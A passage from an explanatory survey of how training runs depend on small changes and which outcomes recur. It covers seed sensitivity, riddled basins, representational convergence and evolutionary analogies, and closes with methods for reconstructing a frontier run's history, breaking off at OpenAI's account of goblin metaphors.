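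The direction of the disturbance made little difference at the start of training. Later, the network withstood random disturbances better than ones in the direction of an extra training step, so a network that is stable against one kind may not be stable against another. Stability also improved with larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and a wider and shallower network. Combining the slower rise with the wider, shallower network helped further but did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

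These barriers probably reflect more than differences in the order of the networks' units. Reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers between them also had less similar internal activity. Kwok and colleagues concede that a better matching method might still find an order that lowers the barriers.

The results are strong evidence of causal dependence, since the copies differ only in their state at one moment. They don't much help a developer who wants to steer training, because nobody can predict where a particular change to a starting weight will lead. In the earlier example, by contrast, a developer could check whether the network responds to shape early in training and encourage that response.

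### Starting from a pretrained model

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far more stable during fine-tuning than networks with random starting weights. Image classifiers became more stable with more pretraining. They were also more stable when pretrained on a set of pictures with 100 classes and fine-tuned on one with ten than the other way round.

In language models, however, longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned one of the MultiBERTs from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some tests when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that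 it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

### When predictions settle

A network's final region can become fixed well before its answers do. Summers and Dinneen trained classifiers identically for a set number of passes through the data, then let the seeds vary. Accuracy varied nearly as much when the seeds began to differ after 50 of the 500 passes as when they differed from the start, and the variation shrank gradually as that point was moved later. Frankle and colleagues' classifiers for the same pictures became stable well before 10% of training. The two studies used different networks and settings, but their results are compatible because networks in the same region can still disagree about individual pictures.

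Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this gradual settling directly. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, split each run at one of four points, and gave the branches the same remaining data in different orders. They measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when the models pool their predictions, which is zero if the models all agree. They then compared the branches with fully separate runs. If b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total, the share of disagreement lost was approximately:

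share lost = 0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

| Training shared before the split | Disagreement lost, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

The last row lies beyond the range they tested, and the formula has to fail near the end of training, because it gives 86% there even though copies with no training left can't differ. The predictions did not become fixed at any step within the tested range. Models that shared half their training still had more than a third of the disagreement found between separate runs. An experiment that repeats only the last tenth of pretraining, like the one described earlier on a model with 1.6 billion weights, may therefore reveal less than a fifth of the disagreement that full repeats would show.

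A run's sensitivity to small changes can also rise partway through. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They made tiny changes at ten checkpoints and continued training the changed and unchanged copies on identical data. After a change at step 2,000, the copies disagreed about the most likely next token 27% of the time after 1,000 more steps, compared with 1% to 1.5% for a change at step 4,000. The copies' average losses never differed by more than 0.06. In one comparison from step 2,000, 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physics changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%.

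The most sensitive checkpoint came at step 2,000 in one run, 1,500 in another and 3,500 in a third, although the runs differed only in their seed. The stable checkpoints all came in the last 1,000 steps or so, when learning rates are usually low, so smaller updates may explain some of the stability. Changing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights, which supports the advice that a restart should restore the run's complete state. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the effect on single tokens was much smaller, about 2%. Even so, only 64% of the texts the copies generated were identical after 1,000 steps, because one different token can change everything that follows it.

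If the sensitive period moves from run to run, a developer would want to recognize it from a checkpoint. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested a related question: whether measurements of a checkpoint can predict how it will respond to a change in training. Starting from many checkpoints of small transformers that learned modular addition, Truong tripled the penalty on large weights for 200 steps and recorded the effect on the test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint. The effect was highly consistent for any one checkpoint. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activity and gradients helped predict how the effect varied within a run. But they did not reliably identify checkpoints in other runs that would respond the same way, since 30% of control tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. Truong also notes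 that a low-loss path between two networks doesn't imply that they will respond alike to further training.

### Clusters of fine-tuned classifiers

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a case in which barriers did correspond to differences in behavior. They studied McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models. Earlier studies of image classifiers had found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, but many pairs of these BERT models had large barriers between them. Juneja and colleagues scored each pair by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, using only ordinary MNLI sentences. A clustering algorithm used these scores to sort the models into two groups.

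The smaller group had 12 models. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, their mean accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 30.1% for the larger group. On ordinary sentences, the means were 83.9% and 84.4%. The larger group's models used sentence structure, but they tended to treat any complete clause of the premise as true. Such a model would conclude from "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" that the doctor slept. The smaller group made this error less often because its models made little use of structure.

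BERT models trained to recognize duplicate questions also formed two groups. Group membership predicted performance on questions with rearranged words, but the group averages differed by only 1.2 points. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models was separate from the other 47 and performed better on unfamiliar sentences.

Juneja and colleagues used checkpoints from three stages of fine-tuning on the duplicate questions to test whether models in the smaller group were just slower to reach the same region as the others. If so, they should all have drifted towards the larger group. Those near the boundary did, but the models in the middle of each group moved closer to that group's centre, so more training was making the division sharper.

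A model's early position therefore helped predict its final group, as in a path-dependent process. But Juneja and colleagues only observed these runs and didn't restart many copies from an early checkpoint, which would have shown how likely a model was to change groups. Fine-tuning also lasted only three passes through the data, and some of the models that seemed stuck might have changed groups in a much longer run.

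Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the groups on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, so the barriers lie on the straight line between groups but not on every path. Some networks along these curved paths did worse on HANS than those at either end. The division into groups also depended on how the networks were trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups, and it did better on HANS. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's output layer first and the rest of the network afterwards, the barriers shrank and the two clear groups disappeared.

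### Riddled basins

The experiments with one-bit changes raise the possibility that no amount of precision would make training outcomes predictable. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) proposes a theory of why this might be so. The theory relies on basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same destination. In the bowl with two wells, the left half is one basin and the right half is the other. A marble's destination is hard to predict only if it is released close to the ridge between them, and measuring its position more precisely narrows the strip where the outcome is uncertain.

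A basin is riddled if every starting point in it has other starting points arbitrarily close by that lead somewhere else. Magnifying any part of the basin reveals more holes, however far the magnification goes. Ly and Gong measure this with the uncertainty exponent, φ. Let ε be the distance between two starting points and f(ε) the probability that they lead to different destinations. For small distances:

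f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

For the marble, φ is 1, so making the measurement twice as precise halves the unpredictable share. If φ is 0.1, making it twice as precise multiplies the share by 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93. Halving the share would then require a measurement 2^(1/φ) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as precise.

| Uncertainty exponent | Extra precision needed to halve the unpredictable share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
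| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0.0126 | About 10²⁴ times |

Ly and Gong measured the last exponent in a network with four weights. Computers typically store the numbers used in training with between two and sixteen significant digits, so 24 more digits of precision are not available.

The theory needs four conditions:

- A symmetry of the network has to create a set of weights that training cannot leave. For example, two units that start with identical weights stay identical.
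- Inside this set, the weights have to keep moving chaotically instead of coming to rest.
- The set has to attract nearby networks on average, but some paths within it have to push them away.
- There has to be at least one other destination elsewhere.

Ly and Gong checked these conditions in the four-weight network, which they trained on eight random data points. As they raised the learning rate, the network went from no riddling to a mixture of riddled and ordinary basins, and then to full riddling.

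Checking every condition directly is impractical in a large network, so for deep networks they relied partly on others' earlier findings. They also directly tested VGG-12, a twelve-layer image classifier trained on handwritten digits with half of the labels corrupted. The measured exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002, and it held across ten orders of magnitude in distance. They used exactly repeatable arithmetic, so rounding differences between runs cannot explain the result. Among starting networks that differed from a reference network by a single bit, 60.7% reached one particular destination. The chance that exactly one of two such neighbours reaches it is 2 · 0.607 · 0.393, or about 48%.

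A destination in this experiment is a place in weight space. Ly and Gong identified each one by which units in the last hidden layer had shrunk to zero. Runs from a grid of about 65,000 starting points reached 1,772 destinations. Many of these could be equivalent in behavior, because a network that has lost its third unit may compute the same function as one that has lost its seventh. Ly and Gong acknowledge that the theory does not predict how much accuracy varies between runs, but they report that performance stayed close to its best level across runs even where the destination was unpredictable.

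Kwok and colleagues' measurements fit the theory at the start of training, when even the smallest disturbances led to large barriers. Later, only larger disturbances led to large barriers, which fits the theory less well because an exponent near zero implies that the size of a disturbance hardly matters. In Ly and Gong's account, sensitivity falls as a network approaches its destination but never disappears, because there are holes arbitrarily close to it. Barriers might not reveal this remaining sensitivity, because two networks can reach different destinations without a large barrier between them.

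Riddling would make it impossible to predict a run's outcome from a nearby run, but we could still estimate how often a recipe leads to each outcome. In the one-bit experiment, knowing one network's outcome was little help in predicting its neighbour's, yet a few hundred runs would be enough to estimate the 60.7% share to within about five percentage points.

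## What recurring solutions show

Tiny changes can lead two training runs to different solutions, yet many outcomes recur. For example, all 36 Pythia models that Trott examined developed strong attention to the previous token. An outcome may recur because almost any successful network has to reach it, or only because the runs had so much in common from the start. Biologists face the same uncertainty when separate lineages evolve similar bodies.

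### The argument from convergent evolution

Gould relied heavily on the work of Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who studied the Burgess Shale animals but came to the opposite conclusion. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argued that evolution is predictable because similar forms and functions keep arising independently, which suggests that life has few workable options. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend. Some bacteria build tiny compartments with a protein shell much like the coat of a virus, although the two evolved separately. The frogs of Madagascar and Asia have each evolved into burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms.

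Conway Morris accepts that chance events led to citrate use in Lenski's bacteria but considers them "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* do so with genes carried on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can pass between cells. According to Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?* (2014), Conway Morris expects all twelve of Lenski's populations to evolve the ability eventually. That prediction is hard to test, because a population that has not yet evolved the ability could still do so later.

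Caribbean lizards provide a natural experiment with a clearer design. Losos, Jackman and colleagues studied the anoles of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998). Each island has long-legged lizards that watch the ground from the base of a tree and slender, short-legged ones that creep along twigs. Other types live in the canopy, on the trunk or in the grass. The same types occur on all four islands, with a few exceptions. Jamaica, for example, has no grass specialist.

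DNA showed that, with two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not close relatives, as they should have been if each type had evolved once and spread. The best family tree required at least 17 changes from one type to another. Trees with 15 or 16 changes fitted about as well, but the researchers could rule out trees with fewer. They concluded that evolution had in some sense replayed the tape four times, with very similar results. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, later found the same for whole faunas. They measured 100 of the islands' 119 species, and nearly every species had a match on the other islands, according to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*.

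According to Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), Gould once told a reporter that the tape metaphor was about grand patterns deep in time, not lizards. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, give a principled reason for this distinction. All anoles inherit much the same body and the same way of building it from an egg, which makes some changes easy and others nearly impossible. Gould's view therefore predicts that close relatives will evolve the same solutions repeatedly. For example, sticklebacks trapped in separate glacial lakes repeatedly lost their pelvic armour because the same gene was switched off. The lizards show that the outcome is stable across four islands for an animal that is already an anole, but not that some other animal would have produced the same types.

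### Which repetitions are independent

Biologists often call it parallelism when lineages with similar ancestors evolve the same new form, and convergence when the ancestors were different. *Convergent and parallel evolution in life habit of the scallops* (2011) uses this distinction. Powell and Mariscal draw a related one based on causes. In what they call Gouldian repetition, natural selection acts on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. They call every other case true convergence, the only kind that counts against Gould.

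The number of repetitions is therefore a poor measure of the evidence. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but this requires an arthropod body and the presence of ants. Camera-type eyes have evolved far fewer times, but in groups as distant as vertebrates, molluscs and jellyfish, and the light they need is available almost everywhere. Powell and Mariscal also ask how specific the shared trait is. Gould would have agreed that fast swimmers tend to be streamlined, so another streamlined animal doesn't help settle the dispute.

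Distant ancestry is only a rough guide to whether two lineages evolved a trait independently, because they may still share an ingredient such as a gene. A shared ingredient undermines independence only if it causes the similarity. For example, the gene Pax-6 triggers eye development in both vertebrates and arthropods, but Powell and Mariscal argue that it does not produce the specific structures that make complex eyes alike.

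Two training runs that differ only in their seed have more in common than any two anoles, because they share the whole training recipe, including the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Their agreement shows that the outcome is robust to the seed, but it provides little evidence about other recipes.

| Models that agree | What they have in common | What their agreement supports |
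|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one recipe | The whole recipe | The seed makes little difference |
| Two architectures, same data | Data and often the optimizer | The architecture makes little difference |
| One architecture, separate data | Architecture and often the optimizer | The choice of data makes little difference |
| A picture model and a text model | The world that both kinds of data describe, and often a transformer design | The outcome may reflect the world itself |

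Extra seeds cannot replace extra recipes. Suppose that half of all recipes for sorting red circles and blue squares always lead to the shape rule, and the other half always lead to the colour rule. One run is enough to show which rule a recipe leads to. Another 19 seeds would produce the same rule, but the chance that the next recipe leads to shape would still be 50%. Five independently chosen recipes that all led to shape would be much better evidence of a general tendency, because this would happen only one time in 32 if recipes were evenly split.

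Different architectures can learn the same solution because of a quirk in their training data. If two unrelated designs both learn to identify circles by colour, the reason may be that every circle in their training pictures was red. A researcher can check by retraining both with circles of many colours, whereas biologists can rarely remove a shared ancestor's influence so directly.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

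In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the boldest claim of convergence between recipes. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their representations (the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce) converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a deeper reality behind appearances. On this view, photographs and sentences are both evidence about the same world, so good models of either would come to organize it in the same way.

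*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) lists three proposed reasons why networks converge on similar representations. Training may favour simple solutions. Larger networks can express more functions, so different architectures are more likely to share a good solution. And fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

By Powell and Mariscal's standard, agreement between picture models and text models should be strong evidence, since they learn from such different data. But some of the picture models in these studies are less independent of text than others. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone.

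How similar two models appear also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with matching texts. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of the ten items closest to each item are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items.

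Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which large models can appear to converge when they do not. Wider layers get higher CKA scores even if their activity is unrelated, because the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of width to test items. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between deeper models is more likely to be high by chance.

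To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If c is a score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and s is the real score, then the calibrated score is:

(s − c) / (1 − c), or zero if s is below c

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with c = 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.60 with c = 0.50. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the apparent convergence is entirely an effect of size.

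In the real data, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models' representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation. Some of the wider trend may still be real, since a correlation of 0.45 remained after calibration.

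*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the connections that two models' networks share.

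Suppose three models each place four items along a line:

| Model | Positions |
|---|---|
| A | Cat 0, dog 1, car 4, truck 6 |
| B | Cat 0, dog 2, car 20, truck 21 |
| C | Cat 0, dog 1, truck 4, car 6 |

All three agree locally, since each item has the same nearest neighbour in all of them. A and B also agree on the global arrangement, with the same three connections (cat–dog, dog–car and car–truck), but their distances differ. The gap between dog and car is three times the gap between cat and dog in A and nine times in B. C has a different global arrangement from A and shares only two of its connections, because C links dog to truck instead of to car.

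With this measure, You and colleagues found that agreement between models generally rose with capability at both the local and global scales. It weakened at both scales as the researchers required the distances to match more closely. The models grouped items similarly, and this similarity extended beyond close neighbours.

Similarity measures can also hide agreement when two networks spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, as in the earlier example of height and width. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to store 64 features in 16 or 32 neurons. Matching scores rose sharply once sparse autoencoders separated the features. With only eight neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks had stored different features.

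The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the hypothesis, that more capable models are more similar in which things they represent as related. It doesn't show that any two models are nearly the same, since a similarity score can rise steadily and still be low.

### Contravariance theory

Contravariance theory concerns models that learn the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns models that learn different ones. The theory starts from a principle that Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned a version of this principle into theorems.

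Layers from two networks can match weakly or strongly. In a weak match, a fixed linear formula converts one network's values into the other's. In a strong match, each unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other, and their values differ at most in scale. The weak match seems much easier to achieve, but the nonlinear step between layers can force the strong one.

Suppose network A has units that compute x and y, and network B has units that compute x + y and x − y. Before the nonlinear step, the layers match weakly, because a linear formula converts either pair into the other. Both networks then replace negative values with zero. A's outputs bend where x = 0 and where y = 0, while B's bend where x + y = 0 and where x − y = 0. A linear formula can't move these bends, so the layers no longer match even weakly. So if two networks match weakly both before and after a nonlinear step,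 the units that matter must match one to one.

A unit matters, or is "used", if the task's inputs take it across its bend and the next layer responds to it. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units in a layer with which any network of that architecture could reach a given loss. If the layer has d units, the theorem guarantees that:

share of units with a counterpart ≥ m / d

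In a layer of 1,000 units, a task that needs at least 800 of them guarantees an 80% match, while a task that needs only 50 guarantees a 5% match.

This first theorem assumes that the networks already match weakly at two neighbouring layers. A second theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes a weak match only at the last layer compared and works backwards, showing that each earlier layer must match too. It requires more assumptions:

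- Each layer has to be minimal, meaning roughly that none of its units is redundant.
- The weights must not belong to an exceptional set where different earlier layers produce the same later one. Such weights would have zero probability if all weights were equally likely, but training does not choose weights that way.
- In the version for approximate matches, the final mismatch has to be small, and the network must not let small differences at one layer correspond to unlimited differences at the layer before.

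The approximate guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. If the possible mismatch doubles at each step backwards, it grows 1,024-fold over ten layers, and the bound depends on the square of that factor, about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these constants for real architectures, so nobody knows how much the theorem guarantees for a large network.

Minimality is the most doubtful assumption. Yamins and Nayebi argue that modern networks probably use much of their width, because adding capacity keeps improving performance, but they leave the question to experiments. In transformers, the theory predicts one-to-one matches among feed-forward neurons but not in the residual stream. Yet only 1% to 4% of neurons in the retrained GPT-2 models had close counterparts across seeds. Those models may be far from minimal, or their outputs may differ too much for the guarantee to be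 useful. Cifuentes's results also depend on restricting the solutions. Certain mathematical models of an environment must have a similar structure if they are minimal and behave in nearly the same way, but models without such restrictions need not.

Even if every assumption holds, two networks can order and scale their units differently, contain different numbers of duplicates and have very different weights. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made recurrent networks more alike in how their activity unfolded but less alike in their weights.

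The theorems also apply only to the task's own inputs, so contravariance does not remove underspecification. In the shape and colour example, a unit that detects circles and one that detects red respond identically to every training picture, so they would count as a perfect match. A harder task helps only if its data separate the two rules, for instance by including blue circles.

### Recurrence and contingency at different levels

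An outcome can recur at one level of description and be contingent at another. The salamander *Hydromantes* and the chameleon both catch insects by shooting out their tongues, but the mechanism depended on what each lineage had inherited. According to Nautilus, the salamander's ancestors first had to lose their lungs, which freed muscles that now fire the tongue in under five milliseconds. Chameleons kept their lungs and use a collagen catapult, which takes about 20 milliseconds.

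Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, similarly argues that predictable patterns can emerge over long periods even though individual mutations are unpredictable. Powell and Mariscal also describe cases where evolution is predictable within a group of related animals but the group's basic body plan was an accident. The equivalent in training would be a recipe that gives the same result with every seed, chosen from many recipes that lead to different results.

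Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point to behaviours and representations that recur across models as evidence that a general theory of training is emerging. The theory they describe would mainly predict coarse averages, and it could do so very accurately without predicting which rule a particular run will learn.

### Counting the convergences that did not happen

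Lists of striking convergences leave out the cases where lineages did not converge. Powell and Mariscal acknowledge that lineages with similar starting conditions have failed to converge far more often than they have converged. Losos wrote in 2010 that repeated radiations like those of the anoles are rare and usually involve close relatives in one region. A biologist would need to know how many lineages lived among ants and never came to resemble them, as well as the 70 or more that did, to judge how predictable ant mimicry is.

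Matches are also easier to find when a researcher searches more places, just as deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but Conway Morris finds one in the American tropics. To count matches fairly, a researcher would choose the places and the required degree of similarity in advance, and record Asia as a miss.

A study of neural networks can do the same by listing the features of interest before comparing the models, then reporting every run in which each feature is absent. It should also allow for errors in the search. Suppose a method detects a feature in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that do not. If it reports the feature in 35% of models, the true share r is given by:

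0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.35, so r = 0.40

Researchers should also count seeds and recipes separately. Suppose a researcher trains models with ten recipes, using five seeds for each, and looks for three features.

| Feature | Runs that have it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 50 | Every seed of every recipe |
| B | 20 of 50 | All five seeds of four recipes, and no others |
| C | 20 of 50 | Two of the five seeds of every recipe |

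B and C both appear in 40% of runs, but B depends on the recipe and C on the seed. A researcher who studied only one recipe would find B in every run or in none, and might mistake its presence or absence for a general fact about neural networks. The same researcher could discover that C varies between runs, but only by training the recipe more than once.

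## Studying a frontier training run that cannot be repeated

A frontier run is one of the largest and most advanced training runs of its time. Developers normally complete such a run only once, so nobody can compare its result with results from other seeds. Researchers have to explain the finished model using what that run produced. Commercial developers publish little about these runs, but some open projects now publish enough to show what a repeat would involve.

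### Why the largest runs happen once

The first obstacle is cost. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models. The largest has about 375 billion weights, uses about 23.6 billion of them for any one token, and saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining. A common estimate of training computation is six arithmetic operations per active weight per token:

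6 · (23.6 billion) · (15.1 trillion) ≈ 2.1 · 10²⁴ operations

By the same estimate, one more run of this model would take about 24 times as much computation as all ten repeated 7-billion-weight runs described earlier combined. A developer with that much computing power will usually prefer to train a better model.

Hardware nondeterminism is a second obstacle because a rerun with the same seed can diverge from the original. Exactly repeatable arithmetic prevents this, but the rerun then reproduces the same model and doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

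Engineers also change large runs during training. After 210,000 steps, the K2 Team changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's running averages and raised the learning rate again from near zero. The team also returned the run to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually after a spike (a sudden jump in the loss). The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the engineers who trained PaLM, a Google model from 2022, had earlier handled about 20 spikes by going back about 100 steps each time and skipping the data that had triggered the spike.

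The finished model therefore comes from one chain of checkpoints among many abandoned branches. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the team's previous model, describes stitching such a chain together afterwards to recover that model's history. In the first phase of the 375-billion-weight run, 184 of the 267 spikes occurred on branches the team later abandoned. No recipe written in advance could fully specify such a run, because the team made some decisions in response to what happened. A new seed would probably produce spikes at other steps and lead to other decisions.

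Rollbacks can also serve as accidental restart replays. Around step 199,555 of one run, the loss jumped from roughly 0.9 to 18, and the team resumed from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. The team then went back to step 196,000. The new attempt passed the same point without a spike, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500. If all eleven attempts had been equally likely to spike, all five spikes would have fallen among the first six only about 1.3% of the time. The state of the network at step 199,500 therefore seems to have mattered, but the team reported this stretch because it was unusual, so the 1.3% figure overstates the evidence.

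Data and software change too. Within a year of *K2-V2*, the team had moved pretraining to a different software framework. Some post-training data would be even harder to recreate. In 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' ratings of answers. A developer that hadn't stored such ratings could not collect the same ones again, because users would be rating a different model.

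### Cleland on traces of the past

Geologists and palaeontologists routinely explain events they cannot repeat. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that their methods are not inferior to experiments. An experimenter tests a general claim by creating conditions and observing what follows. A historical scientist starts from puzzling traces of a past event, proposes rival explanations for them, and then looks for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than its rivals.

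The extinction of the dinosaurs is one of Cleland's examples. In 1980 researchers reported that a thin layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained about thirty times the normal level of iridium, a rare metal. Either volcanoes or an asteroid impact could explain this. Geologists then found grains of shocked quartz in the layer. This mineral occurs at impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, and volcanoes do not produce the kind found in the layer, so most geologists accepted the impact explanation.

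Many palaeontologists still doubted that the impact had caused the extinction. They became more confident that it had after detailed studies of ammonites, extinct shelled sea animals, indicated that species had died out quickly and worldwide. Similarly, the record of a training run may prove that a dataset contained some pattern without proving that the pattern caused the model's behavior.

Cleland's optimism rests on what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. A past event usually leaves many separate effects, and a few of them are enough to infer it, so a detective can conclude that a window broke without finding every piece of glass. The philosopher Derek Turner replies in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that this does not make historical science as reliable as experiment, because scientists may still lack the evidence to decide between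 two rival explanations. Cleland accepts that traces fade and sometimes disappear. In *Historical geology* (2013), Turner adds that some important historical research does not involve looking for a smoking gun.

Turner's objection is especially serious for neural networks. A broken window leaves scattered glass whether or not anyone plans to investigate, but a computer overwrites the weights at every training step and normally discards the gradients. Most of a run's history is lost unless the developer decides in advance to save it. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps for the long term. The largest model trained on about 168 billion tokens between those long-term checkpoints, so a feature that appeared and vanished in that interval would be missing from all of them.

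Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, is more hopeful about cases with few traces. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), Currie argues that historical scientists also use models, experiments and comparisons with similar cases, and combine pieces of evidence that would be weak on their own. Researchers who study a frontier run can do the same.

### What a training run leaves behind

| Trace | What it can help to establish | Main weakness |
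|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | When a feature or behavior appeared | Long gaps between them |
| Loss curves and other logs | When something disturbed training | Averages hide changes in single abilities |
| Records of data and rewards | Whether training contained or rewarded a pattern | A pattern can be present without having an effect |
| Sibling models from the same developer | Whether a behavior goes with a particular ingredient | Models usually differ in several ways at once |
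| Leftover features in the finished network | What the network may once have relied on | A leftover can look essential |

Logs can sometimes contain conclusive evidence of what caused a problem in training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose loss spiked at regular intervals. The developers' software had sorted the training examples by a code calculated from their text, which put duplicates at the same position in every block of data. Too high a learning rate could also cause spikes, but it would not explain their regular timing. Because removing the duplicates would have been difficult, the developers left them in and continued training.

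The same report gives an example of a misleading log. When the developers halved the number of processor groups that shared each batch, a logged measure of how evenly the model used its parts changed because of how the software calculated averages. The model's behavior stayed the same. Without a record of the hardware change, a later researcher might have looked for a change in the network.

Records of training data can help explain stranger behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes models that reject true facts when a question has a particular format. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate collections, so a format may happen to coincide with a certain kind of answer. The researchers built one tool to find such behaviors and another to trace them to specific training examples.

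### Saphra on just-so stories

Researchers who look only at a finished network can arrive at a convincing but wrong explanation of its features. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, made this argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title refers to the habit of studying only finished models, and the essay compares the resulting explanations to just-so stories, such as the tale of how the leopard got its spots.

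Suppose a language model's internal activity is more similar for words that are closely linked in the grammar of a sentence. The model may be representing grammar, or the similarity could arise only because closely linked words, such as "football" and "match", tend to occur together. Saphra argues that the course of training helps decide between these explanations. Some language models learn local patterns first, then learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This fits the grammatical explanation better.

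Other features may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Classifiers performed better when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential.

Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. She was one of the researchers who found the two groups of BERT models and used this method to check that the weaker group was not just slower to learn. But she warns that "Causal claims require interventions!" If a feature and an ability appear at the same time, a third change may have produced both. Checkpoints are better for ruling out explanations, because a feature that first appears long after an ability cannot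 have produced it.

### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

One of the most detailed published reconstructions, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), investigates why the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI traced this harmless habit to post-training for a ChatGPT setting called the Nerdy personality, which used a written instruction to make the model playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This phase used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, an automatic reward scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

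| Step in the explanation | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The habit grew after the release of GPT-5.1 | Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% | Trace |
| By GPT-5.4 it was concentrated in the Nerdy setting | The setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions | Trace |
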